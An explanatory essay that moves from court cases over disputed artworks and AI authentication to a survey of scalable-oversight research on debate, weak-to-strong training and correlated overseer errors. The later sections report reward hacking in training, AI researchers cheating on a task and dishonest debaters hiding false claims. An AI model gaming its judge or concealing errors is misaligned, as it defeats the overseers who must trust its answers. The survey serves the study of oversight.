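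Duveen's experts included the connoisseur Bernard Berenson and Wilhelm von Bode, director of the state museums in Berlin. Getty's *The Man of La Belle Ferroniere* names only one expert for Hahn, George Sortais. Experts had compared the two pictures side by side in Paris. According to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *Hahn v. Duveen*, Hahn's lawyers relied more on historical documents and X-ray images than on style.

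The jurors had to choose between kinds of evidence that they could not check. According to *When judges decide attributions* in Art History News, they included a shirt manufacturer, an upholsterer and two artists, and the artists took opposite sides. Time reported that the jury was deadlocked after 21 days of trial and 14 hours of deliberation. Nine jurors sided with Duveen and three with Hahn.

Duveen had argued that attribution is purely a matter of opinion and that a court cannot decide it. The judge disagreed and ordered a second trial. Duveen avoided it by paying Hahn $60,000, a figure Time's *Art* pages later published. The payment is poor evidence of who painted the picture, because a defendant who expects to win may still settle to avoid the cost and risk of another trial.

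Hahn's husband, Harry, continued to argue for the picture. He studied the chemistry of paint and pointed out that the picture's dark shadows contained natural ultramarine. This could not disprove Duveen's claim that the picture was an eighteenth-century copy, because painters continued to use the pigment long after Leonardo's death.

### The burden of proof and the Calder mobile

When a civil case reaches judgment, the judge must decide it even if the evidence is weak. The side that brings the claim usually has the burden of proof, so it must show that its case is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. It is much lower than the standard in criminal trials, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

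If the evidence leaves exactly a 50% chance that a painting is genuine, a buyer who sues for a refund because it is fake will lose. An owner who sues a critic for wrongly calling it fake will also lose. Newspapers might report the first ruling as support for the painting's authenticity and the second as a sign that it is fake, although the evidence was identical.

In *Greenberg Gallery v. Bauman*, the buyers had the burden of proof. In 1990 four art dealers paid $500,000 for *Rio Nero*, a 1959 hanging mobile by Alexander Calder with 27 black metal blades. Its owner, Patricia Bauman, had inherited it from her father, who had bought it in 1967 from Klaus Perls, Calder's American dealer. The buyers shipped the mobile around the country and repeatedly took it apart and rehung it, but could not get it to move properly. They showed it to Perls, who looked at it for at most ten minutes and declared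 it a copy.

In *Greenberg Gallery, Inc. v. Bauman*, Judge Oberdorfer (1993) explains why Perls's testimony did not convince him. Perls had compared the mobile with an old photograph from his gallery. He testified that every blade was the wrong shape, then admitted that he had not checked them all. During his deposition he looked at all 27 in two minutes and repeated his conclusion. He conceded that a photograph can distort the blades and that part of the mobile looked as if it had been in an accident.

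The defence expert, Linda Silverman, had run the contemporary art department at Sotheby's in New York. She examined the mobile for an hour and a half and judged it genuine, partly because of the signature, which Perls had not discussed. But she refused to use the photograph, so neither expert had considered all the evidence.

Oberdorfer gave great weight to the provenance. The mobile had stayed in the Bauman family since 1967, and Perls's own invoice recorded the sale. If it was a copy, somebody must have made it, swapped it for the original and disposed of the original, and the buyers had no evidence of any of this. He concluded that the mobile was "more likely than not" the real *Rio Nero*, damaged and wrongly assembled.

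He did not have to go that far, since the buyers would have lost even if the evidence had been evenly balanced. His reasoning about the provenance is easy to follow, but it does not fully explain why an experienced dealer thought every blade was wrong. The buyers had never hired an expert to reassemble the mobile. Doing that and then photographing it from the same position as before would have tested Perls's claim more fairly.

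The mobile was still unsold 19 years after the ruling, according to *2009 Calder case* (Laird, 2012), an article by a former general counsel of Christie's. A dealer who testified for the buyers had told the court that any work Perls called a forgery was "ipso facto unsalable", and Silverman agreed that Perls's opinion would destroy the mobile's value. Oberdorfer wrote, "This is not the market, however, but a court of law," accepting that the mobile might not sell despite his ruling.

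Buyers want more certainty than a civil court requires. In Artnet News' *What is the Art Law on Authenticating Works by Old Masters?*, the lawyer Ronald Spencer puts the market's standard closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose a mobile is worth $500,000 if it is genuine and nothing if it is not. A judge who thinks it is 60% likely to be genuine must reject the buyers' claim, but a collector who agrees with the judge should pay no more than $300,000. Collectors also think about resale, so even one who was sure that Perls was wrong might not buy the mobile while everyone else still believed him.

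### Why a court would not declare a work authentic

Joel Thome wanted a court to make the market accept a Calder, which the Greenberg ruling had failed to do. By his account, he asked Calder in 1975 to let him re-create stage sets that Calder had designed in 1936 for a work by the composer Erik Satie. Calder approved the plans in writing but died in 1976, before he saw the finished sets. In 1997 Thome submitted them to the Calder Foundation, which decides what goes into the artist's catalogue raisonné. The foundation consisted mainly of Calder's relatives, according to Herrick's *Arbiters of Authenticity*. The foundation left the sets out of the catalogue and gave no opinion on them, and Thome said he could not sell them as a result.

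Thome asked for damages, a declaration that the sets were authentic and an order to include them in the catalogue. A New York appeals court rejected the whole claim on 1 December 2009 in *Thome v. Alexander & Louisa Calder Foundation*, an opinion by Saxe (2009). According to Laird, the court reasoned that a catalogue raisonné is a private, voluntary project, so the foundation had no legal duty to include a work or give an opinion. It therefore could not order the foundation to list the sets, just as it could not order a scholar to discuss them in a book.

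Arttrak's *Legal 2016* (2016) also quotes the court as saying that courts "are not equipped to deliver a meaningful declaration of authenticity". Experts can disagree, and buyers would ignore a court's declaration unless the recognised authority accepted it, as they had with the ruling on *Rio Nero*. The court added that if buyers insisted on the foundation's approval, the problem lay in the art world's "voluntary surrender" of authority to one body.

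The court called authentication "highly subjective", whereas the judge in *Hahn v. Duveen* had treated attribution as a question of fact. Both are partly right, because who made an object is a fact, but experts often have to rely on their judgment alone to determine it.

Thome's claim failed before trial, so no court weighed the evidence about his sets. That evidence might not have settled whether the sets are Calders, because the answer depends partly on definition. If Thome's account is right, other people built them from plans that Calder had approved. The same question arises with a painting that Rubens designed and his assistants carried out.

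The court did suggest that an owner might be able to sue a foundation for disparaging a work by leaving it out of the catalogue, although Thome had waited too long to make such a claim. Laird points out that a court would have to determine whether the work was authentic to decide whether the omission amounted to a false statement, and this court had just said courts were not equipped to do that.

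### Careful or correct: the Cardsharps

In 2006, Sotheby's specialists judged a version of Caravaggio's *The Cardsharps* to be a seventeenth-century copy of the original in the Kimbell Art Museum in Texas. The auction house sold it for its owner, Lancelot Thwaytes, for £42,000. The buyer was acting for Denis Mahon, a celebrated Caravaggio scholar. At his 97th birthday party the next year, Mahon announced that Caravaggio had painted it, according to Art Law London (2015). By the time of the trial, the picture was on display in a London museum and insured for £10 million.

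Thwaytes sued Sotheby's for negligence. His own solicitors explain in Boodle Hatfield's *Thwaytes v Sotheby's [2015] EWHC 36 (Ch)* (2017) that he claimed the painting had "Caravaggio potential" that the specialists should have noticed, not that it was by Caravaggio. To win on the question of quality, he had to show that no reasonable leading auction house would have ruled out Caravaggio. Sotheby's could therefore win even if its specialists had made a reasonable mistake.

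Center for Art Law's *Sotheby's Challenged in London Court over Caravaggio Attribution* lists Mina Gregori and four other scholars as supporting Thwaytes, and Richard Spear, Helen Langdon and Sebastian Schütze as supporting Sotheby's. The judge, Mrs Justice Rose, compared the two versions of the picture herself. She found the ostrich feather in Thwaytes's version too shiny and the lace cuffs stiff. She thought a layperson could reasonably judge such things in Caravaggio's work because his skill lay in making objects look real.

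Thwaytes's side also pointed to changes the painter had made while working, which can be a sign of an artist inventing a composition. In one place, the painter had lengthened a ribbon. Rose replied that a copyist who had first made the ribbon too short would also have lengthened it to match the original.

She ruled that Sotheby's had not been negligent. She did not need to decide whether Caravaggio painted the picture to reach that ruling, but the art historian Bendor Grosvenor read her comparison as a finding that he probably did not. The comparison does make the attribution less likely, though an artist's second version of a picture may be weaker than the first.

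Most scholars do not believe that Caravaggio ever painted replicas. Their reasoning can become circular if they reject every second version on that basis. Duveen had used the same argument about Leonardo, and Perls about Calder. Keith Christiansen, who thought Thwaytes's picture was an obvious copy, had a better reason for applying it to Caravaggio. He knew of no document showing that Caravaggio made replicas, but he knew of plenty of evidence that other painters had copied him early and well.

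Rose also found that if Sotheby's had consulted outside experts, Mahon would have supported the attribution, but Christiansen and others would have rejected it. She concluded that Sotheby's would still have catalogued the picture as the work of a follower, and that it would have sold for only slightly more than it did, rather than the £11 million Thwaytes's expert had suggested.

Sotheby's had its own reasons to doubt Mahon's judgment. In 1998, working from photographs, he and Gregori had emphatically rejected another possible Caravaggio, *Saint John at the Well*. After a restorer cleaned the painting, they both saw it and accepted it just as emphatically. *Caravaggio's lost 'Card Sharps'? (ctd.)* (Art History News, 2015) describes a Sotheby's note according to which Mahon did not seem to remember his first opinion.

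In July 2022 Christie's sold a version of *The Cardsharps* for £264,600. This was apparently Thwaytes's picture, since *The Cardsharps* (Sotheby's, 2022) has a note referring readers to Spear's book on the trial for a detailed account of it. The price was several times what Thwaytes had received, but less than 0.5% of his expert's £55 million valuation of the Kimbell original. Bidders evidently did not expect the art world to accept the picture as a Caravaggio.

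### The Hals contract

A lawsuit over a small portrait with the monogram of the Dutch painter Frans Hals involved much stronger laboratory evidence. The London dealer Mark Weiss and the investment company Fairlight bought the portrait in 2010 for €3 million. The next year, Sotheby's sold it for them to a company owned by the Seattle collector Richard Hedreen for $10.75 million plus commission. In 2016 French police seized a suspected forgery that, like the portrait, had come from the collector Giuliano Ruffini. Sotheby's then offered to have the portrait tested.

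James Martin tested the painting at Orion Analytical, the laboratory that had also examined the Matter paintings. *Sotheby's v Mark Weiss Limited* (Carr, 2020) reports that he found synthetic pigments that painters did not use until the second quarter of the twentieth century. They were in the ground and the paint, including under the figure, where a restorer could not easily have added them.

The conservation scientist John Twilley reviewed Martin's report and agreed with it. Sotheby's had appointed him, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The check Weiss commissioned was more convincing because he had every reason to hope for a different result. The laboratory he hired also found synthetic pigments that did not exist in Hals's time. It concluded that the picture was either a modern pastiche or an older painting reworked so heavily that large parts of it were recent.

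Weiss nevertheless maintains that Hals painted the portrait. He commissioned another scientist, Erhard Jägers, who questioned Martin's findings. But The Art Newspaper reported from the trial in April 2019 that nobody cross-examined Jägers and that the two sides hardly discussed whether the picture was a fake. Weiss had settled with Sotheby's for $4.2 million shortly before the trial began. Fairlight's barrister questioned Martin for more than five hours about his objectivity, partly because Sotheby's had later hired him. Martin replied that he would never change his findings for a client.

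The trial revealed little about whether Hals painted the portrait because of how the contract was worded. Sotheby's had guaranteed that the picture was not "counterfeit", meaning an imitation intended to deceive, and the sellers had agreed to return the money if Sotheby's determined that it was. The trial judge, Robin Knowles, therefore considered only whether Sotheby's had reached its decision rationally and in good faith, and ruled in December 2019 that it had. According to the Antiques Trade Gazette, he acknowledged that the decision "might not ultimately be correct" and that the opposite view could also be reasonable. He thought it better not to say whether Hals had painted the portrait, because that could affect its value.

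Without that wording, Sotheby's would probably have had to prove the picture was a counterfeit. The pigment evidence looks strong enough for that, but the judge never had to decide whether it was.

Fairlight also relied on an exception in the buyer's contract. The guarantee did not apply if, in 2011, the attribution had matched the "generally accepted views of scholars and experts". Fairlight counted six experts in favour and one against, but the judges refused to decide by counting. Of the three leading Hals scholars, Peter Biesboer had accepted the picture and Claus Grimm had rejected it. After seeing a black-and-white photograph, Seymour Slive had written only that it "could very well be" by Hals. Nobody had tested the picture, and the only publication about it was a catalogue that Weiss had commissioned.

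In the Court of Appeal, Carr wrote that a judge should consider the experts' eminence and how carefully each had studied the question, as well as their number. This is sensible, because one careful examination can be worth more than several quick reactions to a photograph. But the courts also accepted that an expert can safely use a photograph to reject a painting, though not to accept one. Gerson and the Rembrandt Research Project rejected *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple* without seeing it, and the Rijksmuseum now says they were wrong.

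The Court of Appeal dismissed Fairlight's appeal in November 2020. Fairlight therefore owed Sotheby's half the sale price, $5.375 million, before interest and costs. Weiss's gallery owed nothing towards the price beyond the $4.2 million settlement.

The case also showed that a court can give one side access to the other's private examination. In November 2018 a judge ordered Sotheby's to let its opponents inspect its correspondence with its experts, as Art Law & More's *Sotheby's ordered to allow inspection of expert correspondence in ongoing case* (2018) reports. Critics of Art Recognition cannot force the company to disclose its training data. If one of its verdicts became important evidence in a lawsuit, a judge might order the company to show the other side its training images and test results.

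### Why authentication boards stopped giving opinions

Courts usually leave attribution to experts, but the threat of a lawsuit discourages experts from giving opinions. For many modern artists, the recognised authority has been a committee of scholars, dealers and family members. Laird writes that a work may be almost impossible to sell without such a committee's approval.

In 2007 Joe Simon-Whelan sued the Andy Warhol Foundation and its authentication board under antitrust law, which restricts the abuse of market power. Copyright Litigation (2010) compares the case with Thome's, which a court had dismissed at an early stage. A New York court allowed Simon-Whelan's claim to continue, finding that his allegations could support a legal claim if true, without deciding whether they were true. He abandoned the case in 2010.

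The Warhol and Keith Haring foundations no longer authenticate works. Holland attributes such decisions to fear of lawsuits and of damage to experts' reputations. The Pollock-Krasner Foundation had largely stopped authenticating works years earlier.

Even a successful defence is expensive. Sotheby's won the Thwaytes case but had legal costs of £3.75 million, of which the judge ordered Thwaytes to pay £1.8 million within 14 days. Suppose a board charges £500 for an opinion, and one opinion in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs it £1 million to defend. Its average legal cost is then £1,000 per opinion, twice the fee, even if it wins every time.

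Experts are often safer if they decline to give an opinion. According to Chambers, courts in the United States are reluctant to force experts to give one, partly because the Constitution protects free speech. Thome could not make the Calder Foundation give an opinion, whereas Duveen's remarks to a reporter led to years of litigation and a large payment.

When a board closes, owners lose the one opinion that most buyers would have accepted. The public record also becomes harder to interpret, because a specialist who says nothing about a picture may think it genuine, think it fake or never have looked at it. Anyone who counts published opinions, as Fairlight did, may miss the doubts of experts who were afraid to express them. Withheld opinions are hard to count because they leave no record.

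### The Germann sale

Companies that use neural networks can offer owners a verdict when a board will not. In late 2024 the Swiss auction house Germann used Art Recognition's findings to support the sale of three works. One was a watercolour attributed to the Russian artist Marianne von Werefkin, which sold for 15,000 Swiss francs (about $19,600). Popovici told Holland that there was little other evidence for the attribution and called the auction a "turning point". The Times (2025) reported that by November 2025 Germann was accepting Art Recognition's certificates as proof of authentication.

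The sale showed that someone would buy a picture backed by an AI report, but it did not test whether the report was right. Nor does the price show how far the buyer trusted the report. If, for example, the watercolour would be worth 50,000 francs if it were certainly a Werefkin and 1,000 francs if it were certainly not, a buyer who thought there was only about a 29% chance that it was genuine could reasonably pay 15,000 francs.

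Sales like this could also affect later verdicts. If a catalogue accepts the watercolour because Germann sold it as a Werefkin, a developer may add it to a training set as a genuine example. A future network would then learn partly from an earlier network's verdict.

### The Center for Art Law's framework

Germann's policy, as The Times describes it, conflicts with the guidelines that Art Recognition and the Center for Art Law published in November 2025. Popovici and colleagues write that nobody should present an AI result as definitive evidence of authenticity, and that even a high score needs support from experts, provenance research and scientific tests. The watercolour apparently had little such support, although it was sold about a year before the guidelines were published.

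Their main requests to developers are:

- Let qualified outsiders examine a system before anyone relies on it.
- Disclose how many genuine and contrast works are in the training set, what is missing from it and which experts helped to choose the works.
- State the system's limits. A network trained on an artist's late oil paintings, for example, should not judge early drawings.
- Report accuracy, recall and precision, which is the share of "genuine" verdicts that are right.
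- In a legal dispute, disclose how the system was trained, where its data came from and its known error rates.

This information would answer many of the critics' questions about Art Recognition's verdicts.

The testing advice recommends three measures, but none of them tests calibration, even though the glossary defines a confidence score as "a calibrated prediction". Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the share of test pictures that are genuine. The 85% accurate classifier in the earlier Schiele example would have a precision of 85% if half the test pictures were genuine, but only 23% on the submissions that Kallir describes. A developer could report the higher figure and still follow the advice.

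The guidelines also let companies keep trade secrets as long as they reveal enough for "meaningful scrutiny", which leaves each company to decide how much is enough. Two of the four named authors, Popovici and Charney, have ties to Art Recognition, and the guidelines state that a commercial company developed them. The company's experience is useful, but the company also has an interest in standards it can meet without revealing its data.

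The guidelines are voluntary. Popovici and colleagues describe them as best practices and plan to review them every two or three years, but set no penalties and name no body to enforce them. They also refer to laws that bind companies, such as the European Union's AI Act and its data protection rules, but complying with those laws would not show that an attribution was correct.

A contract could give buyers firmer protection. An auction house that relies on an AI report could promise a refund if later laboratory tests show that the artist could not have made the work. The risk of having to pay that refund would give the auction house a reason to check the report before the sale.

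## Experiments on people judging AI answers they cannot check

Nobody can look up who painted a disputed Caravaggio, so we cannot tell from the arguments over Art Recognition's verdicts how often the company or its critics are right. Researchers who study scalable oversight avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and hiding them from the judges.

Most of these experiments share one design. The judge, a person or a weaker AI system standing in for one, has to answer a question without the knowledge or time to work it out. A stronger AI system that has what the judge lacks offers help, but it may argue for a wrong answer. The experimenters know the correct answers and count how often the judge's final answer is right.

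### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long argument alone might recognise it when an opponent points it out. The proposal depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend.

In the first experiment, the judge was a simple image-recognition program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two AI systems chose the pixels, each trying to make the program pick a different digit. With six pixels, this debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

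Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with human judges, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds and quoted passages, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, an arrangement called consultancy.

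| Help for the judge | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the stories had scored 89% on a broader set of these questions, so the debates were nearly as useful as the text. The human judges were also more often right when they were more confident. They gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

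Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. This is a good sign for debate as a training method, since training on a judge's approval makes systems more persuasive.

The judges in this experiment lacked only the text, and the quotation checker gave them quotations they could trust. Without it, a debater could have invented a different story. Quotations from a seventeenth-century inventory could be checked the same way in a debate about a painting, but no such tool could confirm that a lace cuff looks too stiff for Caravaggio.

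In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate worked better than a single adviser on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but otherwise it gave little or no benefit. Letting the judge read the text worked better than any debate.

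The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. A judge who always trusts an adviser that is wrong half the time will be right half the time. When Kenton and colleagues considered only the answers the stronger system would have chosen itself, it was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. Always trusting it would have worked fairly well, but the judge would have accepted all its mistakes. The AI judges came close to doing that, because such an adviser convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate they caught more of the errors but also rejected more right answers.

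### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with debate than with the adviser, a difference that could have been chance.

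The detailed results show how much this comparison depends on the adviser's honesty. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the adviser defended the correct answer, but in only 37% of those in which it defended the wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability p, and judges respond to it in the same way, they will be right this often:

accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring the judges to about 79% accuracy, well above the 70% they reached with debate. Judges do better with an adviser than with debate once the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. But the judges would still be less accurate than the 90% adviser and would catch only 37% of its errors, though catching errors is an overseer's job. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when an adviser argued for the wrong one.

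*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half the people began with a false belief about their topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

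The debate group started ten points lower and finished nine points ahead, so its gain of 16 points exaggerates the advantage of debate. In that group, 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can correct people who start out wrong, but weak evidence that it made them better than guessing.

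Accuracy improved more when Carro and colleagues combined judges into groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate together added nothing. This supports the procedure at the Rembrandt meeting, where each expert wrote down a judgment before the group talked.

Weaker AI systems gained less from the same debates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the AI judges already had the relevant knowledge, so a debate could add little, but that cannot explain Gemma's large drop. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on labelling a stronger system's answers. According to Carro and colleagues' summary,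 debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also fairly simple. A person had to choose between two short statements and did not have to follow a long chain of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

### Training with a critic

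These experiments used finished AI systems, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. One copy wrote a solution, another copy, the critic, argued that it was wrong, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solution, the copy that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A second version had no critic.

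Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a problem called reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak, 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near it. The same model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

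The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot know when to stop.

The judge still had weaknesses. In early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They acknowledge that a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle mistake.

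### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks whether a stronger model can learn the task anyway. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which comes from a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
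2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small teacher is right 60% of the time, the large student 72%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, so its score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

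The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the starting point. Kenton and colleagues measured their 45% from the model trained without a critic. If the starting point is instead the judge's own accuracy, as in weak-to-strong research, training recovered about 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the mathematics problems.

A student model can outperform its teacher because a large model has already learned a lot, and the labels may only need to indicate the task. Scattered mistakes in the labels are also hard to copy. There was a similar hope that a few undiscovered Beltracchi forgeries among the painting networks' training pictures would do little damage. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the student can learn the pattern. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious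 Correlations?*, studied features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it, as a museum's lighting might correlate with genuine works. They found that the student's gains can shrink or disappear when the teacher's and student's data differ in how common exceptions to the correlation are.

The best recent result came from AI systems that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion adjustable settings supervise one with four billion in predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

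According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The 0.97 also depended on the answer key. The AI researchers never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score back each time. Someone supervising a system on questions without known answers would have no such score to guide the search. Some of the AI researchers also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries.

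### Wider gaps and longer arguments

Future supervisors may be much further behind the systems they supervise than the judges and teachers in these experiments were. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the teacher and student were close in size than when the teacher was much smaller.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system grows. They treated oversight as a game between the two and gave each side an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. A 400-point advantage normally means odds of winning of about ten to one. But general ability may help more in some kinds of oversight than in others, so they estimated its effect separately for four games.

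They then considered a chain in which people trust one system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden opponents), 10.0% for detecting a flaw planted in computer code and 9.4% for a wargame. All four fall further when the final system is stronger.

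Splitting a gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail. If each of four steps succeeds 85% of the time, all four succeed only about 52% of the time. The estimates come from games with a clear winner, and the outcome of real oversight may be less obvious.

A judge cannot read all of a long argument, so one debater divides it into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough to check. Early theory assumed that an honest debater could do an impossibly large amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that need far less. But a dishonest debater may still be able to hide a false claim.

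The same three researchers return to this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), using prime numbers as an example. In a version small enough to check, a debater claims that 8,633 is prime because no number from 2 to 30 divides it, none from 31 to 60 does, and none from 61 to 92 does. The last claim is false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97. If the number had hundreds of digits and the possible factors were split into a million ranges, the opponent might know from a quick test that the number is not prime but be unable to say which range contains a factor, and the dishonest debater might not know either.

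In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates the probability of every claim instead of having to find the false one, and the first debater then tries to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If one of 1,000 claims is false and neither side can tell which, the opponent can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. Those estimates are hard to attack, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument has not established its conclusion.

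An honest argument with the same structure would also fail, so the guarantee covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the estimates are slightly off. It is unclear how many important questions have such an argument.

The final small check also has to be reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI system, states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Someone who makes a mistake in 5% of checks will complete ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

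### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

If people cannot do all the checking, another AI system may do some of it. This helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

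shared errors = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose that a system accepts 5% of false claims and its overseer accepts 10%.

| Relation between their errors | False claims both accept | Share of the system's errors the overseer catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.5% | 90% |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 2.5% | 51% |
| Overseer repeats every error (ρ ≈ 0.69) | 5% | 0% |

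The overseer is right about 90% of false claims in every row. Measuring its accuracy alone would not reveal whether it was useful.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, using one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. Choosing an overseer from another developer hardly reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the share was slightly higher across families. The models' accuracy varied so much that it mattered more than who had made them.

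In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes were, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI overseers may miss more of the errors made by the models they check, just as people come to depend more on AI oversight.

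Adding overseers does not solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes. Discussion can make the problem worse. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of the same model discuss a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone wrong answers were corrected more often than lone right answers were abandoned.

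### Radiologists and machine predictions

The judges in the debate experiments were not specialists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied radiologists, whose position is closer to that of an art historian with a neural network's score. The 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with a program's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both.

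The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the program's, which made them more accurate when the program was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the program did not have, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray.

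An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. A patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The program then reports the disease too. If its report were independent and equally strong evidence, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the program had reacted only to the same shadow, its report would add nothing and the probability would still be 50%. An art historian who finds a picture's style convincing could make the same mistake by treating a high score from a network that also responds to style as independent evidence.

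Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists used the predictions, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the program alone. Many more cases would suit a radiologist with the program's help if radiologists learned to combine its predictions properly with their own judgment. The program dates from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current AI is, but radiologists could make the same mistakes with a better program.

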